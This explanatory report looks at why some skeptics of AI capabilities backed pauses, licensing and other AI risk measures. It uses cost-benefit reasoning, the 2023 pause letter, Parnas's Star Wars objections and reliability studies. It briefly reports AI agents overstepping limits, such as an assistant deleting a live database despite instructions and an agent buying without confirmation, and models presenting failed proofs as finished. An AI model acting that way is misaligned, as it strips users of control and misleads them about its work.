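# Skeptics of AI capabilities who supported measures against AI risk

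## What these skeptics doubt and what they signed

A capability skeptic is someone who publicly doubts that current artificial intelligence (AI) methods reason, understand or will lead to human-level AI. Some capability skeptics have nevertheless called for pauses, licensing or other restrictions on AI. The best known is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and author. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Shortly afterwards, in *The Open Letter Controversy*, he wrote that he still thought the systems were unreliable, a very poor basis for getting facts right, and not close to human-level AI. He also thought they could "rip apart our social fabric".

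This puzzled people. Marcus reported a Twitter thread in which people speculated about what he really believed. Whether the two positions conflict depends on exactly what he doubted and what he signed.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text, usually with further training to follow instructions and carry out tasks; ChatGPT runs on one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Because "comparable disaster" is loosely defined, Marcus gave two answers in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026): "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high."

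### Three kinds of doubt

"AI can't really do that" can mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each.

A performance claim is about which tasks a system can do. In spring 2025 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, about that year's USA Math Olympiad. A team of scientists had given the problems to six leading models within hours of the contest, so the solutions could hardly have been in the training data. Experts graded the proofs, and no model scored above 5%.

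A later system can refute a claim like this by doing the task, and later systems have far exceeded it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model overturned a belief that mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years about the planar unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Marcus called the result "Clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026). The 2025 scores are still correct for the six models tested, but they don't show what AI can do in mathematics now.

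Davis and Marcus made a second claim about performance in the same article, and they cared about it more. They wrote that every model had presented its faulty proofs as finished solutions, and none had indicated that it had failed. A higher score does not refute this claim, because a system's score could rise a great deal without any increase in how often it reports failure when it fails.

Claims about understanding are harder to settle. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* (May 2023), Marcus wrote that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks such networks understand the world, while he himself thinks they do not. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, explains why exam results alone will not end this disagreement. Researchers had given their benchmarks names like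 "reading comprehension" and "commonsense reasoning", assuming that a good score requires humanlike understanding, but it may not. Those who deny that LLMs understand argue that people have poor intuitions about how much statistical correlation can achieve at this scale.

A model can also fail a test despite having the ability being tested. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. A child may fail a false-belief test, which checks whether the child understands that someone else can believe something untrue, only because the question was worded confusingly. A model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the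 relevant competence.

So a claim about understanding can be refuted only if the skeptic names some behavior that would count against it. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), by Kevin Leyton-Brown and Yoav Shoham, proposes a test that starts with a fixed set of questions making up a subject and a score for each answer. Its first requirement is an average score above a passing grade of, say, 0.7. Nobody can ask every question, so the tester draws a random sample and relies on a statistical bound such as Hoeffding's inequality. If scores run from 0 to 1, the chance that the average over *n* random questions exceeds the true average by ε or more is at most exp(−2*n*ε²). With *n* = 150 and ε = 0.1, that is about 5%, so if a model averages 0.8 on the sample, the tester can be roughly 95% confident that its true average is above 0.7.

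That is a good test for anyone who accepts that understanding means answering questions well. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience of the world, and that text cannot supply it, has no reason to be persuaded by 150 correct answers or by any larger number.

The third kind of doubt is a trajectory claim, about where a method leads. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, also from March 2023, Marcus called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, agreeing with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun still held this view in July 2026, after leaving Meta to build a different kind of system. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports on a conference where he argued that LLMs were a dead end.

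Only an AGI built by the doubted method would refute the claim outright, and for that people need to agree on what AGI is. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) with the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others. They defined AGI as an AI that at least matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, gave each a weight of 10%, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

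A rise of 30 points in about two years seems to count against the off-ramp view, but both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. A trajectory skeptic would predict a missing ability of this sort. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the standard requires parity across the whole profile, so strength elsewhere can't make up for the gap. Others read the same framework as a sign that AGI is near. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director led the work on the definition, relayed a forecast based on it that gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. Even a score of 100% might not settle the argument, because if the system combined a language model with other components, people would argue about which component was responsible for the result.

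### What the public texts asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in 2023. The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

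The rest of the letter gets less attention, though it matters more for someone like Marcus. It called for research to shift toward making existing systems more accurate, interpretable, robust and trustworthy. It also asked policymakers for measures that someone who thinks AGI is a century away could fully support: new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

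The letter's stated reasons were more mixed. It raised the prospect of machines flooding information channels with propaganda and, two sentences later, of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Skeptics who signed were endorsing a set of demands along with some reasons they might reject.

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" also needed a definition, since nobody can measure the power of a system that does not exist yet. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold. The pause would not affect products already on the market or most AI research. To readers who thought AGI was hype, the institute's answer began "That's OK". The letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures.

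The second text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence stating that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety released it on May 30, 2023, and more than 350 people had signed by the time Goudarzi (2023) reported on it that day, among them Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement names no measure, so a signatory could favor a pause, a licensing system or just more research.

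Marcus did not sign it, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) noted. In an interview carried by the Taipei Times (2023), he said that the extinction scenarios were "not that concrete" and that he worried more generally about systems "that we don't have very good control over". He did sign the text that would have stopped training runs, whereas this one would have stopped nothing. One would expect the reverse if signing depended on how frightened a person is.

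On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a third text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be developed safely and kept under control, and "strong public buy-in".

The statement sets no time limit and doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or how to measure the buy-in. The preamble describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", whereas the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks". A system could meet the second threshold well before the first. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, said the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense", just a proposal to require adequate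 safety measures.

A trajectory skeptic should read this statement quite differently from the pause letter. If LLMs will never lead to superintelligence, a prohibition on superintelligence would not restrict work on LLMs, so the skeptic gives up little by signing, though they might also see little point in it. The pause proposed in the letter would have restricted the largest LLM developers immediately, whether or not LLMs could lead to superintelligence.

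*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) repeats the superintelligence prohibition and adds demands for off-switches on powerful systems, legal liability for developers, and testing of chatbots before release. It also demands that companies represent their systems' capabilities and limitations honestly, which skeptics of those capabilities might want too.

### Who counts as a case

The pause letter of spring 2023 had both supporters and opponents among people who believed in powerful AI, and among people who doubted it. Bengio explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he had signed because progress had accelerated unexpectedly. LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued against the letter in a public conversation, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*. With Marcus, they cover all four combinations, and each cell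 of the table gives the person's view of the risk.

| | Backed the pause | Opposed the pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Denied that LLMs understand the world in any depth** | Gary Marcus: feared criminals and unreliable systems in wide use; less concerned about extinction | Yann LeCun: saw real problems with control and factual accuracy; thought a takeover very improbable |
| **Stressed how much LLMs could already do** | Yoshua Bengio: feared disinformation soon and possibly harmful autonomous systems later | Andrew Ng: saw bias and concentrated power as real harms; saw no realistic risk of AI escaping control |

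Marcus and LeCun shared the "off-ramp" view but disagreed about the pause. Marcus took the same side on the pause as Bengio, his opponent in a 2019 debate that Marcus called "heated." Beliefs about risk don't match the rows or columns neatly either, since all four people acknowledged present harms and differed most sharply over loss of control.

Ng fits this group least well, because he doubted that AGI would arrive soon but not that AI was useful. He called GPT-4 amazing and wanted something better built soon, but thought AGI might be 30 to 50 years away. LeCun's "opposed" refers to regulating research and development. He said in the same conversation that he was "all for regulating products" that reach the public.

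For that reason, "supports restrictions" is too vague a criterion. This report counts someone as a skeptic who supported a risk measure if dated public records show that they doubted AI capabilities in one of the three ways and supported a particular measure, meaning any restriction or duty intended to reduce harm from AI. By this rule, LeCun qualifies for his support of product regulation but is a counterexample on the pause. Signing the extinction statement is not enough by itself, because the statement contains no measure.

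The dates matter because someone who expressed doubts in 2021 may have changed their mind before signing in 2023. Bengio, for example, wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. Davis expressed doubts both before and after signing. He and Marcus wrote a 2019 book arguing that current approaches were not producing AI that people could trust. Aaronson's *If AI scaling is to be shut down* lists Davis among the signatories of the pause letter, and two years after signing, Davis was still writing about models that could not tell a failed proof from a good one.

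## Why doubting AI's abilities does not settle whether to restrict it

In spring 2023 Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist spending a year at OpenAI to work on AI safety, put four questions to the signers of the pause letter. One was for the skeptics, who he said had been ridiculing GPT as a stochastic parrot with no common sense until about a week earlier: "How can you have it both ways?" He had heard the reply that GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid. By that logic, he wrote, GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer, so the safe course would be to scale up as fast as possible. He had more patience with people who expect AI to kill everyone, because he thought their conclusions followed from their premises, though he didn't share their view.

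In December 2024, the journalist Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* that it was fun to say that AI is "fake and sucks", but evidence was mounting that it was "real and dangerous". Marcus, the essay's main target, replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that Newton had made the common mistake of thinking that a stupid AI can't be dangerous.

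### How a system can be both stupid and dangerous

Spelled out, the argument from doubt to inaction goes roughly like this:

1. AI can do serious harm only if it has advanced abilities.
2. Current AI lacks those abilities, and current methods won't supply them soon.
3. So AI won't do serious harm soon.
4. A costly restriction is worth having only if it prevents serious harm soon.
5. So costly restrictions on AI aren't worth having now.

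A capability skeptic accepts step 2. The main problem is step 1, which is false of technology in general. Marcus wrote in March 2023 that "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power often depends on access. His example was that one idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. A reader of his blog brought up the Morris worm, a program that did a lot of damage as it spread across the early internet in 1988, although its code was unremarkable.

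A commenter on Aaronson's post used an analogy to argue that AI can be bad at what it is meant to do and still be dangerous. Someone who says he is building a gun straps a firework to a stick and points it at you. You tell him it's a bad gun. He comes back with a thousand fireworks on the stick, which is still a bad gun but now puts you in danger.

The analogy works best for claims about understanding. A phishing email can defraud its victim whether or not the system that wrote it understood the text. Claims about performance are different. A system that cannot write working code is of little use to a hacker, so doubting that ability is a reason to worry less about AI-assisted hacking. Claims about AI's trajectory mostly affect how likely someone thinks a much more dangerous system is, and how soon they expect it.

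Aaronson suggested that a stupid system is a reason to build a smarter one. But harm can rise with ability for a while before it falls. In *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance*, from April 2023, Marcus described how Microsoft's Bing chatbot had accused a lawyer of sexual harassment after misreading an op-ed that reported the opposite, and he called GPT "just smart enough to be dangerous". A much weaker program could not have produced a believable accusation, and few people would have been using it. Harm also depends on how much people use the system. If a new model makes half as many errors per answer and people ask it ten times as many questions, the total number of errors goes up fivefold. Building a smarter system would reduce harm from mistakes if reliability improved faster than use grew, but it would not reduce harm from deliberate misuse, because a model that writes better phishing emails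 is also more useful to criminals.

Marcus also didn't accept that scaling would bring safety, because he expected GPT-5 to be somewhat better than GPT-4 but to have the same kinds of flaws. That expectation makes it harder to justify stopping anyone from training GPT-5, since it would be so much like GPT-4.

### A rule for deciding

It helps to separate the things that a supporter of a restriction could be relying on. A simple rule is to support a measure if

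p × r × H + D > C

where

- p is the probability, in the supporter's own judgment, that dangerous capability arrives within the period in question;
- H is the loss if it arrives and nobody has prepared;
- r is the share of that loss that the measure would prevent;
- D is the ordinary harm that the measure would prevent, meaning harm that needs no further advance in AI;
- C is the cost of the measure, including any benefits of AI that it delays.

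For illustration only, in arbitrary units, let H be 10,000, r be 5% and C be 10.

| p | p × r × H | D needed to justify the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | none |
| 5% | 25 | none |
| 1% | 5 | more than 5 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | more than 9.5 |

With these numbers, the break-even point is p = 2%. Above that, the measure is worth having even if it prevents no ordinary harm. Someone who puts p at 0.1% can still consistently support the measure, but their support depends almost entirely on D, so they have to show that it would prevent a good deal of harm from AI roughly as it exists now.

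Marcus has relied on both parts of the sum. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026), he listed ordinary harms such as phishing, disinformation and deepfake pornography. When he called for a boycott in September 2026, he wrote that the leading labs were "already causing harm, and things could conceivably get much worse". The present harm belongs in D, and the possible worse harm belongs in p × r × H unless existing systems could also cause it.

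### Matching the reason to the measure

D is the harm that the measure prevents, which may be much less than all the harm AI does. Someone can be right that chatbots are doing enormous damage and still be wrong to support a restriction if it wouldn't reduce that damage.

A limit on training mainly affects p × r × H, since it delays systems that don't exist yet. Rules for deployment, such as testing before release or liability for harm, affect D. Another commenter on Aaronson's post imagined an engineer who lets an AI check the plans for a building, which then collapses. The commenter thought the law should target the engineer's neglect of duty rather than the scaling of AI. The commenter also wanted strict, enforced standards for fair hiring, which would give the makers of hiring software a reason to make it fair.

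The pause letter's central demand was a limit on training. A skeptic who signed it because of what GPT-4 was doing in 2023 therefore still has to explain why that was a reason to limit training.

One candidate is that a pause in training also slows deployment. It would do so to some extent, because nobody can release a model that nobody has trained. But GPT-4 would have stayed on the market, and so would smaller models that developers were already running on ordinary hardware and connecting to the internet. The writer Robin Sloan says in *stop ai march* that even if model development stopped at once, absorbing the existing models would keep businesses and researchers busy for decades. He offers this as a reason to slow down, and it suggests that people would lose less from a pause than they fear, which lowers C. But the continued use of existing models also lowers D, because most of the ordinary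 harm would continue during the pause. The more a skeptic expects the next model to resemble the last one, the less ordinary harm they can expect to prevent by delaying it.

It is more plausible that a pause gives people more time. Regulators are slow, and safety researchers were finding that their work on one model went out of date when the next came out a few months later. But six months is short. Aaronson read the letter as asking for time for research more than for legislation, and the commenter who wrote about the collapsing building would have chosen eighteen months, which seemed long enough for a government to write sensible rules and short enough to make it hurry. Marcus estimated that a global treaty takes about a decade. So this premise depends on what people would do with the time. If a regulator is about to finish a set of testing rules, a six-month pause could make a real difference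 to D. If legislators haven't started, the pause will probably end before they finish writing the rules.

Skeptics can also admit that their forecasts may be wrong, as Marcus did in 2024. He said he would "bet a lot" that returns from scaling up LLMs were diminishing, but he wouldn't bet the entire species on it, and even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason to start preparing immediately. In the example above, a 5% chance of dangerous capability is more than enough for the measure to pass. Marcus could be wrong about diminishing returns without dangerous capability arriving, but if it arrived in only half of such cases, p would be 2.5% and the measure would still narrowly pass.

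Past mistakes give skeptics a reason to take this possibility seriously. In April 2023 Marcus wrote that GPTs don't do scientific discovery, and that they "regurgitate ideas; they don't invent them." Three years later an OpenAI model overturned the long-held belief about unit distances. A skeptic who was so wrong about what AI would do in mathematics should not put p at 0.1% based on similar reasoning.

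This seems to be the best of the three premises, and it is the only one that directly supports limiting training. A skeptic who relies on it backs the pause because the skepticism might be mistaken, which is as coherent as insuring a house that you don't expect to burn down. But a six-month pause long before the danger arrives may prevent very little of the loss, so the further away a skeptic thinks the danger is, the smaller r should be for a pause now.

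### Later, not never

Many skeptics doubt LLMs without doubting that AGI will come. Marcus says that AGI "will come, just not soon", and that it needs new ideas, with LLMs as one tool among many. LeCun also expects other methods to succeed. This view leaves open how low p should be.

Even if LLMs never become AGI, the chance that a replacement arrives soon may not be very low. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, grants for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI. It then estimates the wait for a replacement with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The post's numbers follow from a simple form of the law. If *t* years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, the chance of waiting at least *s* more years for the next is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The transformer,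 the design behind modern LLMs, dates from 2017, so *t* was 9. This gives a median wait of another nine years and a 25% chance of waiting three years or less. For a breakthrough as large as modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, *t* was 16, which gives a 25% chance that the next one comes within a little over five years.

This method is rough. It depends on which discoveries count as landmarks, and it assumes that one more breakthrough of that size would be enough, whereas a skeptic may think AGI needs several. A powerful system could also come long after the invention it relies on, as ChatGPT did in 2022 after the transformer in 2017. Alexander thinks the gap would be shorter next time, because most of those years went into scaling up and the computing power now exists. But even a heavily discounted estimate matters. If only one in five such breakthroughs led to dangerous capability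 within the period, a 25% chance of a breakthrough would make p 5%, and p × r × H would be 25 in the example.

The argument for inaction also depended on step 4, that only harm in the near future could justify a costly restriction. This is wrong when preparation takes a long time. If a treaty takes ten years and AGI is fifteen years away, work on the treaty must start within five years.

The view that dangerous AI will come later, not never, supports some measures much better than others. If the danger comes from a different method in the 2030s, a short pause in LLM training would do little to prevent it and might even push researchers toward that method. Institutions and treaties that apply to any powerful system, however people build it, look more useful. Limits on computing power fall in between, because they would catch a new method only if it also needed enormous training runs, as Alexander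 expects.

Stix and Maas (2021) argue in *Bridging the Gap* that present policy work may keep its value for longer than people assume, in reply to the objection that future AI may be so unlike today's that such work will be useless. They add that the way society handles AI's near-term problems will affect how vulnerable it is later. Marcus called LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for later systems that might be harder to control. A commenter on Aaronson's post similarly defended the pause as practice, since nobody should test a sprinkler system for the first time in a burning building. A skeptic can fully accept this reason for a pause, though it would justify a short pause more easily than a long one.

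### Precaution and very small probabilities

The rule needs numbers that nobody really has. In 2023, when Marcus suggested a 1% chance of disaster, he called it a thought experiment and added, "We have no earthly idea." A common response appeals to the precautionary principle. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, describes this as the view that governments ought to require steps to minimize a threat if it may be dangerous and its size and development are uncertain.

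Aaronson also asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press or the radio, and when the precaution would ever end. These are fair questions for anyone who argues only that AI's effects are unknown and that bad people will misuse it, because both were true of the printing press. A skeptic who relies on D has to argue that the preventable harm from AI is large compared with the downsides of a restriction. The restriction should then end when the harm it can still prevent no longer justifies those downsides. The commenter with the fireworks made a more practical suggestion, to pause until researchers know how to tell whether going ahead creates an immediate peril.

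A deeper worry is that a large enough H can justify anything. If p stays at 0.1% and r at 5%, raising H from 10,000 to 10 million raises p × r × H from 0.5 to 500. The measure then passes easily, although nothing about AI has changed. If "it's not 0%" were reason enough to restrict AI, it would also be reason enough for almost any restriction on almost anything.

A small probability of a huge loss can also count against a measure. Mandel points out that too much precaution could block a technology that humanity would have needed to survive some other threat. If that has a probability of 0.01% and the same loss of 10 million, C rises by 1,000, twice the 500. The decision then depends on which remote disaster one happened to think of. It is better to use only probabilities supported by some evidence, and to require an explanation of how the measure would help. For a remote danger, r is as uncertain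 as p and can be negative. Some critics of the pause argued that hardware and algorithms would keep improving during it, so the next large training run would bring a bigger and more dangerous jump in capabilities.

The probabilities people gave in 2023 were low but not absurdly so. Mandel reports a study in which forecasters with strong track records gave a median estimate of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. These estimates fit p in the original example only loosely, since dangerous capability could arrive without killing everyone. Using them gives 1.9 and 15, the first below the cost of 10 and the second above it. For most of the people in this debate, the decision therefore depends on ordinary disagreements about a few percentage points, what a measure would achieve, and D, rather than on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

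### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on why

Two people can reach the same answer from very different estimates. With the original H, r and C, someone who sets p at 20% and D at 0 gets 100, while someone who sets p at 0.1% and D at 12 gets 12.5. Both should support the measure, though each may find the other's reason unconvincing.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized." According to his *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), people in a well-functioning legal system often agree on a result, and on fairly narrow grounds for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

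Stix and Maas applied the idea to AI policy two years before the pause letter. They feared that public quarrels between people working on AI's near-term problems and people working on its long-term dangers would lead policymakers to treat both as interest groups. They thought an incompletely theorized agreement made sense when the underlying disagreement looked intractable, at least in the time available, and a practical problem was urgent. Measures against AI-driven disinformation were one of their examples. One person may support such measures to protect elections now, and another because a badly misinformed society would handle advanced AI badly. People can support these measures without assuming that AI will get much better, and the measures could still be useful if it does.

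The pause letter was partly an agreement on an action among people with different reasons for supporting it. O'Callahan (2023) described three separate risks that motivated the letter's supporters (loss of control, social and economic upheaval, and malicious use) in *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter*, and thought each was a good reason to slow down. The extinction statement is closer to the reverse, because its signatories agreed on a reason and left the action open. Stix and Maas had warned about agreements on principles too vague to lead to any policy.

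They also warned that agreeing quickly on one policy can cut short the discussion that would have led both sides to prefer another. If the skeptics' reasons support deployment rules much better than a limit on training, for example, joining a campaign for a pause could draw attention away from those rules.

An agreement of this kind can also break when circumstances change, because nobody has settled how far it extends. A skeptic who backed the pause to give regulators time would want to lift it once the regulators had their rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would kill everyone, thought six months was far too short. According to Aaronson, people who share Yudkowsky's view would end the pause only when they understood AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why the systems won't do anything bad. If the labs had agreed to the pause, its supporters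 could have been disagreeing by the autumn about whether to extend it.

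## The argument from unreliable systems

Marcus signed the pause letter because he thought LLMs were unreliable and companies were deploying them widely anyway. In his post about signing, he said the letter asked for a short pause on one project that used a technology with "known risks with no known solutions". He thought the companies were irresponsible, none of the top labs was remotely transparent, and governance of AI barely existed. He told The New York Times that this was "a perfect storm". He wanted proper measures for AI, like those for medicine, aviation and cars.

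Skeptics who make this argument say that LLMs have no dependable model of the world because they learn to predict text. As a result, LLMs make errors that are hard to foresee and sometimes fail to follow instructions. Companies give them to enormous numbers of people and let them take actions such as sending messages, issuing refunds or editing databases. Because few rules require anyone to catch the errors first, some errors do harm.

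The argument's first step is the most disputed. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the journalist John Pavlus described his "intellectual whiplash" at seeing a team at Apple call the reasoning of these models an illusion and, soon afterwards, models win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He thought the science was far from settled.

But the argument doesn't need its first step, because people can count errors without knowing what causes them. The first step adds a prediction that the errors will persist. More training on text shouldn't remove errors that come from something missing in the design, but better training might remove errors that come from how developers have trained the models so far.

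### Parnas and the missile shield

In the 1980s David Parnas, a software engineer and professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, had already treated doubt about what computers could do as a reason for restraint. The United States was planning the Strategic Defense Initiative, known as "Star Wars", to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. Its computers would have to detect an attack, calculate trajectories, tell warheads from decoys and aim the weapons. Parnas sat on the panel that advised the program on this computing. The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985) reported that he had resigned from the nine-member panel, which paid each member $1,000 a day.

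Parnas resigned on June 28, 1985, and sent eight short essays with his letter. He did not object to military work in general; he had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. In the essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas 1985), he first explained why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In a system that behaves continuously, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so an engineer can rule out surprises with mathematics and a moderate amount of testing. A program has a vast number of separate states, and a tiny change in the input can send it into a completely different one, so an engineer who tests some cases learns little about the rest.

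He argued that ordinary software works as well as it does because programming is a "trial and error craft". Companies release a program once they are finding new errors slowly enough to satisfy management. Users then run into more errors and learn to avoid them, and programmers fix what they can. He mentioned programmers flying to Navy ships by helicopter to fix errors.

The missile software could not have improved this way. Nobody could test it realistically before a nuclear war. Its designers could not know what weapons and decoys the enemy would use, and the battle would be over too quickly for anyone to debug the program. Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded."

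The program's planners were considering AI as a solution. Parnas objected most to programs built from rules of thumb collected from experts, where the programmer adds another rule whenever the old ones miss a case. He trusted these even less than conventional programs, because "One never knows when the program will fail." Marcus makes much the same complaint about LLMs, although they learn from data and are a very different kind of program.

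That December Parnas repeated the warning to a Congressional committee, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. In a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, he added that he had thought the public was being misled and hadn't wanted to take part. Other computer scientists disagreed, and some debated the question at MIT in 1985. Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that nobody ever built the system, so Parnas's prediction was never tested.

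Parnas's argument applies only partly to LLMs. A chatbot that drafts emails is tested under realistic conditions every day, its user can ignore a bad draft, and its developer can correct the model next month. Trial and error works there, although the public is harmed by the errors. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer, is closer to the missile shield if it can do something irreversible in a situation that nobody tested. Parnas's reasoning therefore supports keeping software out of certain jobs more than it supports stopping developers from training it.

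### Measuring reliability apart from ability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) starts from failures of AI systems. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

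To see whether such failures were becoming rarer, the researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set had 165 tasks that required web browsing, file handling and reasoning. The other had 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking or giving a refund. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail on purpose and asked the agents how confident they were.

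Their measure of consistency shows how reliability differs from ability. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because the user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36, although its score on many benchmarks would be 80%.

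Over the 24 months, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Their reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the others. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Many models handled a broken tool well but did worse when the researchers only reworded the request. On the browsing and reasoning tasks, the models did not get noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Davis and Marcus had made a similar complaint about the Olympiad proofs.

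But the study also found that recent models' stated confidence matched their average success rate much better, and that the best models broke far fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers worked on these abilities deliberately. If so, better training can reduce at least some kinds of unreliability, which counts against the prediction that they are built into the method. The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one agent setup for each, and developers have since released stronger models.

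Those stronger models are still not dependable employees. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's general capability index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Why better systems can do more harm

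The expected number of failures is the error rate multiplied by the number of uses, so a more reliable system can produce more failures if people use it more. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time and people use it a million times, which gives 100,000 failures. If its successor fails only 1% of the time but people use it a billion times, there are 10 million failures, a hundred times as many.

The larger total doesn't show that anyone should restrict the new system. The billion uses also produced 990 million successes, and each user is better off with the new system than with the old one. In the rule p × r × H + D > C, more use raises D, the ordinary harm a measure could prevent, but it can also raise C, because a restriction would take away more benefits. The large total matters most when the harm falls on people who didn't choose to use the system, when one failure can outweigh a great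 many successes, or when a minor precaution would prevent many of the failures.

Chatbots' answers about voting are a good example, because a wrong date can keep someone from voting. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took questions verbatim from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

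Gardner reported that about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, versus 14% for the same questions in English.

If ten million people each asked one such question and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, 590,000 people would get a misleading answer. This is only an illustration, since real voters may use the products in different proportions and ask different questions. Some would check the answer, and some would have found the wrong date on a website anyway. To estimate how many votes were lost because of the chatbots, researchers would need to compare chatbot users with similar people who looked up the rules another way.

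Other tests also found many errors. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could have seriously misled someone. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Gardner's figure for clear factual errors, across all types of question, was 5.1%. Differences in the questions and in what counts as an error could explain much of this gap, so the percentages aren't directly comparable and don't show a trend.

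The Washington Post asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, traced many of the mistakes to websites whose incorrect information also seemed to come partly from AI. If several chatbots rely on the same bad page, they make the same errors, so asking a second chatbot is a poor way to check the first.

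### Errors in long tasks

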